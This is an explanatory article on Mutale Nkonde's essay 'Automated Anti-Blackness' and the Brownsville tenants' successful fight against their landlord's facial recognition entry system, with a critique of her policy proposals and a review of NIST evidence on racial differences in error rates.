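# Mutale Nkonde on facial recognition: "Automated Anti-Blackness", the Atlantic Plaza Towers dispute and the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act

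## The facial recognition dispute at Atlantic Plaza Towers, 2018 to 2019

Mutale Nkonde, founder of the nonprofit AI for the People, wrote the essay "Automated Anti-Blackness: Facial Recognition in Brooklyn, New York", published in the 2019-20 volume of the *Harvard Kennedy School Journal of African American Policy*. Automated anti-Blackness is her term for racism against Black people that works through data-driven systems people assume are objective. Her case study is Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brownsville, Brooklyn, where mostly Black tenants spent more than a year fighting their landlord's plan to replace their electronic key fobs with facial recognition.

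### How a facial recognition entrance works

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing a captured face with stored faces. At an apartment door, residents first enroll by standing in front of a camera. The software converts each image to a template, a numerical description of the face, which the system stores and uses for comparison instead of the picture. (Some systems keep the picture too, which became a point of contention in Brownsville.) When someone later comes to the door, the camera captures their face, and the software computes a new template and scores its similarity to the stored ones. Two captures of the same face never produce exactly the same numbers, because light, angle and age affect them, so whoever runs the system has to choose a threshold score for a match. The door unlocks only if the best score reaches that threshold, and the system can then log a name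 and a time.

Nelson Management Group, the landlord in Brownsville, promised tenants in a flyer that they would "touch nothing and show only your face", according to Pulse Uganda's *The landlord wants facial recognition in its rent-stabilized buildings. Why?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from March 2019. The flyer described identification, which searches a face against everyone enrolled, because a person who shows only a face has claimed no identity for the software to check. Verification checks a face against one claimed identity, as when a resident taps a fob and a camera confirms that the fob's owner is holding it.

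Such a system can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it mistakes one person for another and may admit a stranger or log the wrong resident. In a false non-match, it fails to recognize an enrolled resident and refuses them entry. A stricter matching threshold keeps out more strangers but also locks out more residents.

Identification makes the trade harder as the building gets bigger. Suppose a stranger has a probability *p* of matching any one stored template by accident. If the comparisons are roughly independent, the chance of matching at least one of *N* templates is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. McElroy, in *Disruption at the Doorstep*, put the number of faces at stake in Atlantic Plaza at nearly 5,000. With *N* = 5,000 and *p* at one in 100,000, the chance comes to just under 5 percent, or about one stranger in twenty. A false non-match rate of 1 percent also sounds small, yet a resident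 who comes home twice a day would find the door shut about seven times a year. (Both rates are illustrations and not measurements of the system in Brownsville.)

### The building and the proposed system

Atlantic Plaza Towers has 718 apartments in two buildings. They were built in the late 1960s under Mitchell-Lama, a New York State program for middle-income housing, and Nelson Management bought them in 2007, according to Gothamist's *Brooklyn Landlord Wants To Install Facial Recognition Tech At Rent-Stabilized Complex* (2019). In early 2016 the company signed an agreement that keeps the apartments rent-stabilized for 35 years, amNewYork reported. Rent-stabilized apartments are privately owned, but the law regulates their rents and services, and a landlord needs approval from a state agency, New York State Homes and Community Renewal (HCR), to change a service. A new way of opening the front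 door counts as a change of service, so Nelson had to apply to HCR. The tenants could formally oppose the plan only because of this requirement, which doesn't apply to ordinary market-rate buildings.

By the tenants' own figures, about 90 percent of residents were people of color and more than 80 percent were women. According to amNewYork's *Brownsville tenants file opposition against landlord’s plans for biometric security system*, visitors already had to pass an unlocked door, a door that needed a fob, a guard's station and another door that needed a fob, and dozens of cameras covered the lobbies, elevators and hallways. Residents also had to provide a photograph to get a fob.

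The proposed replacement came from StoneLock, a Kansas company whose customers included large corporations and government bodies. McElroy called it the company's first publicly known attempt to put facial recognition into a New York housing complex. McElroy was not a neutral observer, having co-founded the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project. According to the landlord's flyer, enrollment would take under a minute. The device would use near-infrared wavelengths to capture features such as the shape of the face and its reflectivity beneath the skin, and would map about 5 percent of a user's facial information. It would then encrypt the data and store them on a server that would never leave Nelson Management's control.

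Encryption protects the data from thieves and outside companies but not from whoever runs the server, and the tenants' main worry was their landlord. Their lawyers also noted that StoneLock would take and store a JPEG photograph of everyone who entered, including guests. Colleen Dunlap, StoneLock's chief executive, answered that the customer can turn this function off and can set the system to immediately delete whatever it collects. Both statements can be true, but they leave the landlord to decide whether the photographs are taken and kept. McElroy wrote that StoneLock itself would also get the tenants' faces to test its algorithms on. A company spokesperson denied this, telling CityLab (2019) that StoneLock had no access to the captured data, and McElroy offered no evidence to the contrary.

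### From the application to the filing

Nelson Management applied to HCR in July 2018. According to the tenants' lawyers, in Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord’s Application to Install Facial Recognition* (2019), the company did not tell the tenants, who found out that fall when HCR wrote to them and gave them 20 days to respond. Some got the letter after the deadline, and others heard of the plan only from neighbors. Part of the reason was that residents had to be photographed to get a key to the complex's new mailboxes, and some had refused and were receiving no mail.

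On a late October morning, five tenants, all of them Black women, gathered in one of the lobbies to tell their neighbors about the facial recognition plan. A few days later, management sent them a notice with security-camera stills of them and a warning that residents were not to canvass or "loiter" in the lobby. According to Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights*, the pictures were marked with the women's apartment numbers, the date and the time, and the notice threatened fines. New York law lets tenants meet peacefully almost anywhere in their building if they do not obstruct the passageways. Management said the women had been in the way, but the pictures did not clearly show this. One of the women, Johnnie Mae Robinson, had lived in the towers for about 50 years. She had refused a guard's request to leave because it was her building. The manager wrote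 back, "this is not your building, you are a resident of our building."

These cameras had no facial recognition. Somebody in the office had to look at the stills, work out who the women were and find their apartment numbers. The new system could do this automatically for everyone, at every entry. Tenants had other examples of how management used its footage. Icemae Downes, a longtime organizer who had lived there since 1968, said she got a memo after she brought home a heater. It was reasonable for tenants to judge the new system by how the landlord had used the existing cameras.

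Two younger tenants, Tranae' Moran and Fabian Rogers, were floor captains of the tenants' association and became the campaign's best-known organizers. Moran was born and raised in the complex. *Automating Gentrification in Times of Crisis* (McElroy, 2023) quotes a later interview in which she objected that management was adding a face scan and did not want to remove any of the existing surveillance. The association voted unanimously against the plan. In January 2019 Brooklyn Legal Services, which had heard about StoneLock from a client facing eviction, sent HCR an objection that lawyers said 400 residents had signed. The lawyers asked whether Nelson Management could use records of tenants' movements in eviction cases, and whether the police or federal immigration agents could obtain them.

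In February the company sent a security representative to explain the system. Tenants said he could not answer basic questions about accuracy or storage, though he told them the system would ensure the "right people" were entering the building. Nelson Management said that no one could opt out, which its spokesman called standard practice, and that it would share nothing with a third party without a court order. This promise did not fully answer the lawyers' question about evictions, since a landlord who takes a tenant to housing court would be using his own records. Rogers, then 23, told Gothamist that the whole process made him feel he was "on an eviction ticket".

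Relations got worse one weekend in March, when building staff called the police while tenants and lawyers were handing out information in the lobby. The police determined that no crime had been committed. The landlord's spokesman said an "outside group" had been blocking the entrance, while the lawyers said they had reminded staff of the tenants' right to organize there.

### The legal arguments

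On May 1, 2019, Brooklyn Legal Services filed a formal opposition of nearly 40 pages with HCR on behalf of 134 tenants. Nearly 350 tenants had objected in some form by then, according to Gothamist's *Is It Facial Or Is It Racial?* (2019). The article's title comes from a chant at the tenants' protest outside HCR's offices in Queens on the day of the filing. The lawyers made four quite different arguments.

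The tenants' first objection was that the building didn't need the system. It already had a guard, cameras and fobs, and Nelson had not identified any security problem there that would justify more. In the letter announcing the change, Nelson argued that lost fobs could end up in the wrong hands and that fobs had become relatively easy to duplicate. Those are real weaknesses, but the company also indicated that residents would still need fobs for some parts of the complex, where the same weaknesses would have remained.

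The privacy argument was the most awkward for HCR because it rested on the agency's own rulings, which had approved electronic fobs in other buildings with conditions. Landlord v. Tenant's *DHCR Approves Replacement of Entry Keys with Key Fob System, with Conditions* summarizes a 2016 decision in which the agency let a landlord record entrances but not departures, and required him to see proof of identity without keeping a record of it. (DHCR is the older name of the HCR division that handles these cases.) The lawyers argued that a database of face templates could not meet such a standard. But in the same decision HCR let the landlord photograph every adult and link the picture electronically to the fob, and it rejected the complaint that logging entrances invaded privacy. Nelson used this to argue that biometric data, meaning body measurements that can identify a person, were the same as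 a photograph.

The tenants answered that a person can replace a stolen password or credit card but not a face. The same is true of a face in a photograph, and most facial recognition software can compute a template from an ordinary picture. I think a stronger argument for the tenants is that the machine at the door compares every arrival with every template, whereas a photograph in a fob file is used only when someone looks at it.

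On discrimination, the lawyers wrote that Nelson could not guarantee the tenants, mostly women of color, uninterrupted access to their homes, because researchers had found such software less accurate for women and for people with darker skin. They feared that these tenants would face more false non-matches. They called StoneLock itself untested and relied on studies of other systems.

The tenants' remaining argument, that the system would breach their leases, did not depend on the research about bias, because it would hold even if the software never made a mistake. The Rent Stabilization Code forbids landlords to disturb a tenant's "privacy, comfort, peace, repose or quiet enjoyment" and requires them to offer renewal leases on the same terms as the old ones. The lawyers argued that requiring tenants and their guests to surrender biometric data would completely change those terms.

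The tenants asked HCR to hold a hearing, refuse the application, and rule that the technology was inappropriate in any rent-regulated building. Their ally the New York Civil Liberties Union opposed mandatory use in *In Opposition of Facial Recognition Technology in Residential Buildings*, but would have accepted such a system for tenants who gave informed and explicit consent. By the fall, the tenants had expanded their demands and were calling for a citywide ban.

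### The landlord's case

Nelson Management's public defense was brief and hardly changed. A spokesman said that its "sole goal" was the safety and security of residents, and that it wanted the newest technology at all its properties. Convenience was a secondary argument, and the flyer promised a "frictionless" entrance. On privacy, the company said that its supplier had assured it that the data were fully encrypted and "never exposed to third parties", and that it would follow whatever HCR recommended. Robert Nelson, the company's president, told The New York Times that he was "taken aback" by the reaction.

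Tenants suspected that the facial recognition system's real purpose was to catch them in small lease violations and make room for wealthier people. Downes said that the landlord wanted "new tenants who don’t look like us." The company could cite in response a turnover rate that had dropped to 2.56 percent, from an average of 5.19 percent between 2008 and 2015. This is its best evidence against the idea that Nelson was already emptying the towers. It is weaker evidence of what he planned to do, and few tenants willingly leave a stabilized apartment when rents around them are rising.

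Not all tenants reject the technology. At Diego Beekman, a Bronx complex that tenants took over in 2003 after years of crime and disrepair, management spent $2.5 million on fobs linked to facial recognition. In THE CITY's *Facial recognition finds its match in once crime-plagued Bronx housing complex*, one man there credits the cameras with helping to turn the neighborhood around. The safety argument was stronger there because the complex had a history of crime. It also matters that the owners were tenants.

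### The hearing and Knickerbocker Village

In October 2019 the New York City Council held a hearing on proposals to make landlords disclose biometric systems and provide physical keys on request. Moran and Rogers testified, as did Anita Booker, a neighbor who described the system as one more pressure on poor tenants in a gentrifying district. Rogers said that security had been the landlord's concern, not his, and that the existing cameras and fobs already made him feel "like a criminal", even though he paid his rent on time. City officials testified that they did not know where landlords had installed facial recognition in residential buildings and could not map it.

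Facial recognition was certainly in use at Knickerbocker Village, a complex of about 1,600 apartments on the Lower East Side with many older Chinese residents. Its management introduced a system from the Israeli company FST21 after Hurricane Sandy, with a pilot in 2013, though some accounts date the installation to 2014. The owner never applied to HCR, which has maintained that no application was required because the complex comes under a different state housing program. Christina Zhang, a tenant, gave the Council a clear example of false non-match when she said that people lined up and danced in front of the cameras, hoping the door would open. Another tenant leader found the system convenient when it worked. In 2019 the owner promised only to evaluate alternatives, and in June 2023 McElroy reported that tenants had still not managed to get rid of the system.

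### The withdrawal and what it decided

Nelson dropped his plan on Tuesday, November 19, 2019. He told tenants himself, turning up unexpectedly at a town hall they had arranged in the complex with representatives of elected officials. Gothamist gave the day as Tuesday and reported that a formal statement followed the next day. The date follows from The Real Deal's *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (2019), which picked up the story that Friday, November 22. "Most tenants have never seen Nelson before," Moran said. Rogers called the announcement a "great half step", with a state ban on the technology in homes still pending.

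In his statement, Nelson thanked residents and stakeholders for their feedback and gave no further reason. Rogers and a co-author wrote in City Limits (2023) that tenants had no legal grounds to sue their landlord and that a "shame-campaign" was their only means of redress. Months of press coverage probably did wear Nelson down, as this suggests, but lawmakers were by then proposing restrictions at every level of government, and his application had been waiting at HCR for sixteen months with no decision in sight. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these influenced his decision.

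Because the application was withdrawn, HCR never decided whether StoneLock was lawful in a rent-stabilized building, and it did not rule on any of the four arguments. The outcome committed Nelson Management only to what it had announced and set no precedent for other landlords.

HCR did rule on a related question three weeks later. The owner of a small Chinatown building wanted a fingerprint scanner at the entrance. The agency refused in January 2018 and rejected his appeal on December 12, 2019. According to Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can't Install Biometric Entry System in Rent-Stabilized Building*, HCR found that the scanner would intrude on privacy far more than the building's existing fobs, and that this outweighed any added security. That reasoning would apply to face templates with little change, and it resembles the Brownsville tenants' argument. But the ruling concerned fingerprints,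 and it affects only landlords who need HCR's permission. Other landlords kept installing facial recognition. In August 2026, Documented's *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* counted 182 New York apartments, rented since 2021, whose StreetEasy listings had advertised facial recognition as a security feature.

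## The argument of "Automated Anti-Blackness"

Nkonde's seven-page essay appeared in *Anti-Blackness in Policy Making* (2020), a volume that Chidi Agu and Danielle Simms edited for the Kennedy School's student-run journal. It is part reportage and part policy paper. Nkonde begins with a tenants' meeting she attended at Atlantic Plaza Towers one night in mid-November 2019, then goes back to colonial New York before turning to rules for public housing. She also had a stake in the story, because she had worked on AI policy with the office of Yvette Clarke, the Brooklyn congresswoman who introduced the federal housing bill.

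### The author and her part in the housing bill

Nkonde began as a broadcast journalist, working for the BBC, CNN and ABC. She later worked in external affairs at Google in New York, then left in 2018 for Data & Society, a research institute in the city, to study how algorithmic systems affect Black people. According to Data & Society's *Mutale Nkonde*, she founded a series of technology briefings on Capitol Hill during that fellowship. AI for the People, which she started in March 2020, combines the two careers by using journalism, television, film and music to challenge the belief that advanced technology is neutral. The essay came out two months later, on May 31, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Mutale Nkonde*, her profile at the Harvard internet research center where she was then a fellow.

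According to the essay's author note, Nkonde was part of "the team that introduced" three bills to the House of Representatives, including the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act. There is little independent confirmation of this. Her Berkman Klein profile has almost the same sentence, including a garbled name for two of the other bills ("Algorithmic and Deep Fakes Algorithmic Acts"), so both texts probably come from a biography that she supplied. The Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study (NDIAS) profile, *Mutale Nkonde*, lists her as an AI policy advisor in Clarke's office, but fellows usually supply those profiles too.

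The Columbia Journalism Review supports a similar claim, reporting that she advised Congress on Rep. Yvette Clarke's deepfakes bill, in a passage excerpted in Berkman Klein Center's *Legislation aimed at stopping deepfakes is a bad idea* (2019). Data & Society's profile credits her with work on two Clarke bills and doesn't mention the housing bill, though the profile may predate it. When Clarke's office announced the housing bill in July 2019, Clarke said that she had drafted it herself and named no advisers. Members of Congress seldom do, so this is weak evidence either way. Nkonde's role is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly her own word. Her role matters because the essay presents the bill as lawmakers' answer to the tenants and mentions her work on it only in the author note.

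### From the tenants' meeting to the lantern law

The tenants had advertised their meeting as a community forum on facial recognition, which intrigued Nkonde. In her experience, advocacy against biometric technology was often done for the Black community but "rarely driven by Black people". She found at least 75 Black people of several generations discussing the privacy implications of the technology. Some outsiders, she writes, might dismiss them as unsophisticated out of racism and classism. Her policy proposals depend on this scene, since it is her evidence that the people who live with a system are competent to judge it. (The description would fit the town hall where Nelson announced his withdrawal, but she doesn't mention him, and it may have been an earlier meeting.)

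She also learned there that management was using its cameras to catch tenants committing minor infractions, such as not separating their recycling, and was sending them the picture with a fine. She says this is illegal in New York State. Amnesty International later used the same words for the recycling example, in quotation marks, so it may be quoting her essay rather than independently confirming the claim.

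As a historical precedent, Nkonde cites a 1713 New York law that required any enslaved person over 14 to carry a lantern at night so that White people could easily see them. She calls lanterns the cutting-edge technology of their day and argues that the landlord's plan mirrors their use. The comparison works best on who has to do the work of being seen, since enslaved people had to carry lights and tenants would have had to enroll their faces to get home. It works less well on other points, because the 1713 law explicitly singled out enslaved people, while Nelson's plan came from a private company and applied to every resident regardless of race. Nkonde also writes that Nelson, like the legislators of 1713, associated Black people with crime, but she offers no evidence of what he thought.

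She doesn't really need that claim. Her definition of anti-Blackness, which she takes from a sociologist's 2014 opinion piece, has three parts: debasing Black people's humanity, "utter indifference" to their suffering, and denying their right to exist. A landlord can be indifferent without hostility, or without thinking about race at all. The third part is a very strong thing to allege about a door, and she doesn't argue it separately. (She names the sociologist as Michael P. Jefferson and the newspaper as the Washington Post. Her own endnote has Michael P. Jeffries in the Boston Globe.)

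### Objectivity and the word "bias"

Nkonde argues that automated anti-Blackness is "particularly potent" because people assume data-driven systems are objective. To challenge this assumption, she cites the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who argued in *Weapons of Math Destruction* that algorithms are opinions written into code, because developers choose the inputs and decide how much weight each one gets. This describes a scoring formula better than facial recognition software, which learns its weights from example faces. But people still choose which faces to train and test the software on, and where to set the matching threshold, so O'Neil's conclusion still holds for a slightly different reason.

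Nkonde puts more emphasis on who the developers are. She reports her own audit of the AI research teams at Google and Facebook, which found one Black member at Google and none at Facebook. The audit can't show that the lack of Black researchers made any product less accurate, and neither company supplied the system in Brownsville. Her point that companies often struggle to obtain datasets with Black faces bears more directly on accuracy. One Google contractor tried to fill the gap by offering Black homeless men in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Nkonde accepts that this might diversify a dataset but calls it "deeply unethical".

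The gift cards help explain why Nkonde finds "bias" too weak a word. If the only problem were skewed data, the scans in Atlanta would count as progress. Following Simone Browne's *Dark Matters*, a history of surveillance, she argues that the term leaves out how people turn AI against African Americans in particular and reproduce older patterns of racism. She then cites two tests from 2018. One examined gender classification software, which guesses a person's gender from their face. In the other, Amazon's software wrongly matched members of Congress with mugshots, errors she calls an example of automated anti-Blackness.

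Her most alarming scenario applies this second test to an apartment entrance. Because the law hardly regulates biometric data, building managers could argue that they want criminal history to count in decisions about access. If they connected the entrance to a mugshot database, the software might mistake a resident for someone with a record. The resident could then be unable to get in and, if the building works with the police, could face unjust detention. The tenants' lawyers had mostly worried about false non-matches, but this error would be a false match. At the illustrative rate of one accidental match in 100,000 comparisons, a search against 100,000 mugshots would produce at least one false match about 63 percent of the time. (A careful operator would set a much stricter threshold for such a search, which would reduce this a lot.)

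Nobody proposed such a link in Brownsville, and Nelson Management had promised to share nothing without a court order. Parts of the scenario have happened elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, caused by facial recognition misidentifying someone. One of the men, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers, and sometimes banned them from its stores, because of false matches. In 2019, Clarke's office said that Project Green Light, a Detroit police program that included facial recognition, was operating in properties funded by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). So subsidized homes were already connected to police systems when Nkonde wrote, although the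 known wrongful arrests did not stem from facial recognition in housing.

### The recommendations

Nkonde also writes that governments are spending more on facial recognition, so taxpayers are paying for systems that discriminate. Intellectual property law protects the algorithms, which makes it hard for officials to hold the developers to account.

Her answer draws on two theories. Design justice, from the communications scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, puts the groups that a technology affects at the center of designing it, and judges policy by impact and not by intention. Co-creation, which Katerina Cizek, William Uricchio and Juanita Anderson documented at MIT, means making decisions jointly with communities, in ways that come out of social movements. Put together, they amount to writing AI policy with the people it affects. Nkonde makes three recommendations:

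1. Government vendors should have to conduct impact assessments on all algorithmic decision-making technologies, meaning regular evaluations for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination. If any facial recognition system proves to have any discriminatory impact, the technology should be banned in all properties under the control of the New York City Housing Authority, which runs the city's public housing.
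2. The Housing Authority should create an Office of Science & Technology, where a team of public interest technologists would oversee how the agency uses emerging technologies.
3. There should be a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public housing, to allow an independent investigation into emails dating back to 2009 about its use in properties under city control. The investigators should include residents of each building that uses the technology, along with computer scientists, social scientists, artists, lawyers and activists from places that have banned it in public spaces.

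The first recommendation is stricter than it looks, because one discriminatory system would end the use of all of them. But it leaves the testing to vendors, who have an interest in the result, and the proposed office would have to check their work. According to the essay, only 1.4 percent of researchers in public interest technology are Black, so an office that hired from the field as it stood could easily repeat the problem Nkonde found at Google and Facebook. The third recommendation is puzzling because she doesn't explain what the emails are or how she knows of them.

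A moratorium also has a drawback. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the federal bill in *Banning facial recognition technology in public housing would be misguided* (2019), arguing that public housing tenants should have the same innovations as everyone else. Nkonde could answer that most people who unlock a phone with their face have chosen to, while Nelson Management planned to let nobody opt out.

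She closes by calling for comprehensive privacy laws covering "all uses of biometric data in public life". Her example, ShotSpotter, is a poor one. The New York police use this network of microphones to detect gunfire, and it may well raise questions about warrantless searches, but a biometric privacy law might not cover it because the sound of a gunshot is not a measurement of anybody's body.

### Whether an accurate system would pass

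Nkonde rejects "bias" as too narrow, yet she explains impact as "in our case the error rate with facial recognition systems". A vendor whose software made equally few mistakes with everyone could therefore argue that it had passed her assessment, and the Housing Authority could install it once the moratorium ended.

The lantern law suggests why more accurate software can't be all she wants. Lanterns didn't cause anyone to be misidentified, and brighter ones would only have made the law more effective. Similarly, management in Brownsville used its cameras to correctly identify the women who were talking to their neighbors in the lobby, and that was what frightened people. More accurate software would have made such identification easier.

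Her recommendation can also be read in a better way, since the assessments cover fairness and discrimination as well as accuracy, and "any discriminatory impact" need not mean unequal errors. Suppose the city put flawless cameras only in housing where most tenants are Black, and used them to issue fines. The burden would fall on Black tenants however well the software worked, and the system would fail the assessment. This reading fits the rest of the essay much better, but Nkonde would have had to write it into the recommendation, because vendors can be expected to choose the narrower one. Joy Buolamwini, whose research on gender classification Nkonde cites, is clearer about this in Biometric Update's *MIT experts weigh in on how to govern AI*: "Accurate systems can be abused." Buolamwini asks whether people want such a system to exist at all. Of Nkonde's proposals, the privacy law answers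 that concern best, since it would apply whatever the error rate.

### A private building and rules for public housing

None of the three numbered recommendations would have stopped Nelson Management, because they concern government vendors, the Housing Authority and public housing, and Atlantic Plaza Towers belongs to a private landlord. Nkonde acknowledges that the complex is not public housing. She calls its rent-stabilized apartments "rent controlled", which is the name of an older, separate New York scheme.

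Starting with public housing is reasonable. The city controls it and can decline to buy a system without regulating anyone else's property. Brownsville also has the highest concentration of public housing in New York, so many of the tenants' neighbors would benefit. And some residents of Atlantic Plaza Towers receive assistance from Section 8, a federal program that pays part of low-income tenants' rent, often in private buildings, so public money gives the government some influence over private landlords too.

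Still, Nkonde introduces her list as a way to regulate facial recognition in "New York State housing", and most of that housing is private. Her privacy law could cover it if "public life" includes the entrance to a private building, but she doesn't say whether it does. In City Limits, Rogers and his co-author later supported a City Council bill against collecting biometric data in residential buildings generally, which was closer to what the Atlantic Plaza tenants needed.

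### Design justice and the tenants' success

Nkonde writes that using design justice and co-creation "has been extremely effective" for the tenants. In her account, press coverage centered on their stories, the bad publicity influenced policy, Nelson withdrew, and legislators took up the issue.

The publicity probably mattered, but the two theories seem to add little to the explanation. The tenants leafleted, collected signatures, protested and filed a legal opposition, much as tenants did long before the term design justice existed. Nobody invited them to help design the entrance, and they didn't want it. They also had help from Buolamwini and other prominent AI researchers, who supported the filing, according to Legal Services NYC. Nkonde also calls Nelson's withdrawal "the first policy shift", but Clarke had introduced her bill about four months earlier, so the withdrawal can't have prompted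 it.

Nkonde may only mean that the campaign took the form these theories recommend, with the people at risk leading it and lawyers and researchers working for them. Clarke's office described the tenants' uproar as "a catalyst" for the bill, which is good evidence that affected people can get a legislator to act. But to show that design justice made the difference, she would need a comparison, for instance with a building where experts led the opposition and lost.

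### Her other work on facial recognition

The essay builds on two articles that Nkonde published in 2019. She cites "A.I. Is Not as Advanced as You Might Think" for the audit of Google and Facebook, and "A Case for Critical Public Interest Technologists" for her proposed office at the Housing Authority. As a fellow at Notre Dame in 2020-21, she worked on a "Facial Recognition Tool Kit: A Guide for Black and Other Advocates of Color". Its title indicates that it was for the people who, according to the essay, rarely get to lead such campaigns.

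In the fall of 2019, she was less hopeful about what such campaigns can do. In September, she predicted that the harm to minority groups was only "step one" and that a ban would come when the technology was used against people with more power (Berkman Klein Center, *A facial recognition ban is coming to the US*, 2019). About two weeks later, she called a federal ban unlikely because Washington does not favor "anything that seems to undermine business or innovation" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). The two statements are compatible if the first is about the long run. But Brownsville, where she went some weeks later, is a small counterexample to the first prediction, because mostly Black tenants there got a landlord to back down while he was targeting only them.

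In June 2020, days after the essay appeared, IBM announced it was leaving the facial recognition business, and Amazon suspended police use of its software. Nkonde attributed much of this to timing. IBM had written to the Congressional Black Caucus while Congress was considering police reform, and this "really put Amazon in political danger", she said in Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition*. She gave much the same explanation for Nelson, that companies retreat when their product becomes an embarrassment. She still saw a need for law, warning in July that "we do not have the laws to protect us" when cameras capture our images, as quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *How can we ban facial recognition when it's already everywhere?* (2020).

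Nkonde has not always been careful with numbers. In May 2021 she told CNN that commercial systems from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were "40% inaccurate when identifying Black people", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *People of color have a new fight* (2021). Two figures in her essay are close to 40 percent, but neither supports that claim. One is a 35 percent error rate in guessing the gender of darker-skinned women. The other is the share of Amazon's false matches that involved people of color, nearly 40 percent, which measures how the errors were distributed, not how often the software made them.

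Her proposal for impact assessments has had more influence than the rest. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mutale Nkonde* traces the impact assessment language in a 2022 federal privacy bill to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which she had campaigned for. Congress did not pass that bill either. Since then she has mostly worked on other kinds of AI. According to the Center for Critical Race + Digital Studies' *Mutale Nkonde*, she took part in a Senate AI forum in 2023 and White House roundtables in 2024, and AI for the People turned to shareholder activism in 2025. In the VII Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Threat to the Real*, an interview from about 2024, she discusses racism in the data behind language models and generated images. Trellis' *Mutale Nkonde* describes her doctoral research at Cambridge on how policies governing the design of language models affect Black people.

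"Automated anti-Blackness" does not seem to have caught on as a scholarly term. The Social Science Research Council lists Nkonde's *Automated Anti-Blackness* (2020) in a citation library, but there is no visible debate over the concept. McElroy, writing about the same building, prefers "landlord tech" and groups Atlantic Plaza Towers with other low-income complexes, mostly in non-white neighborhoods, where landlords introduced surveillance without tenants' consent. McElroy's term covers Knickerbocker Village, which has many older Chinese residents and which Nkonde's term fits badly. But "landlord tech" makes no reference to history, so it would not lead a reader to connect facial recognition at a Brownsville building with the lantern law.

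## What the evidence says about errors by race

Nkonde's essay bases its claim of racial discrimination on two tests from 2018, neither of which resembled the use of facial recognition at an apartment entrance. Better evidence appeared in December 2019, a month after Nelson dropped his plan and five months before the essay was published. It confirmed that most of the software tested made more mistakes with Black faces, but the large racial gap was in false matches, not in the false non-matches that the tenants' lawyers had feared.

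### The two tests from 2018

In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial software products could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and Nordic countries. The products misclassified about 1 percent of lighter-skinned men and up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women.

Nkonde calls these products facial recognition systems and asks whether they are "for all people, or just White people". But sorting a face into preset categories is a different task from comparing two templates. A program could mistake a woman for a man every time and still recognize her reliably if her template stayed much the same from day to day. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, objected that many people cited such studies as evidence against facial recognition, which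 the studies had not tested. *Gender Shades* does show that companies can sell face software that works badly for Black women. It also led to improvement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Microsoft quickly reduced its errors by balancing its training data.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested recognition by using Amazon's Rekognition to search for every member of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. Nearly 40 percent of those 28 were people of color, who made up 20 percent of Congress. It therefore wrongly matched about 10 percent of the members of color and 4 percent of everyone else. The search involved more than 13 million comparisons, so roughly one in 480,000 produced a false match. Rekognition wrongly matched so many members partly because the database was large.

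Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent that the documentation recommended for law enforcement. It added that a database with disproportionately many people of color would produce more false matches for members of color. The ACLU answered that an inaccurate default was dangerous when users got so little guidance. Amazon was right that the test did not measure Rekognition at its best, but a building manager without training might well leave the default alone. Amazon's point about the database is also sound, but in Brownsville it would have been an argument against the technology, because about 90 percent of the residents in the database would have been people of color.

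### The 2019 federal study

Grother and his colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs large public tests of facial recognition, tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, including mugshots, visa and immigration portraits, and snapshots from border crossings. Each algorithm had one fixed threshold for everybody, as most working systems do.

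False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration portraits, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. In the American mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and elderly people had more than middle-aged people. The tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers were mostly women of color, and some were old enough to have lived there for 50 years, so they were close to the hardest population for this software to identify accurately.

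False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates, though Grother and colleagues warned that this might reflect the time between photographs. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. The researchers attributed the contrast to image quality. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of running results, lists two causes of such errors: too little light on dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall or short. Both could easily happen at an apartment door, so the lawyers' worry about lockouts was reasonable, but the study gave them less support than they might have expected.

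Summaries of the study often omit this distinction. In August 2026, Documented reported that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to "misidentify" non-white people. That range applies to false matches, but a tenant could easily think it meant the door would lock her out 100 times as often.

But the study also found that a few developers, including the French company Idemia, supplied identification algorithms with no detectable racial gap in false matches. Grother and colleagues concluded that owners have to know how their own algorithm performs, because they can learn little about any one product from an average over 189 algorithms.

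### Accuracy in 2026

The overall error rates from 2018 and 2019 are out of date. Errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. As of March 30, 2026, the best system for comparing two mugshots missed a true match about once in 500 tries, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June, Grother (2026) wrote that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" with a recent leading algorithm, a good image and a fairly recent photograph of the person in the database. His caveats included twins and demographic differences.

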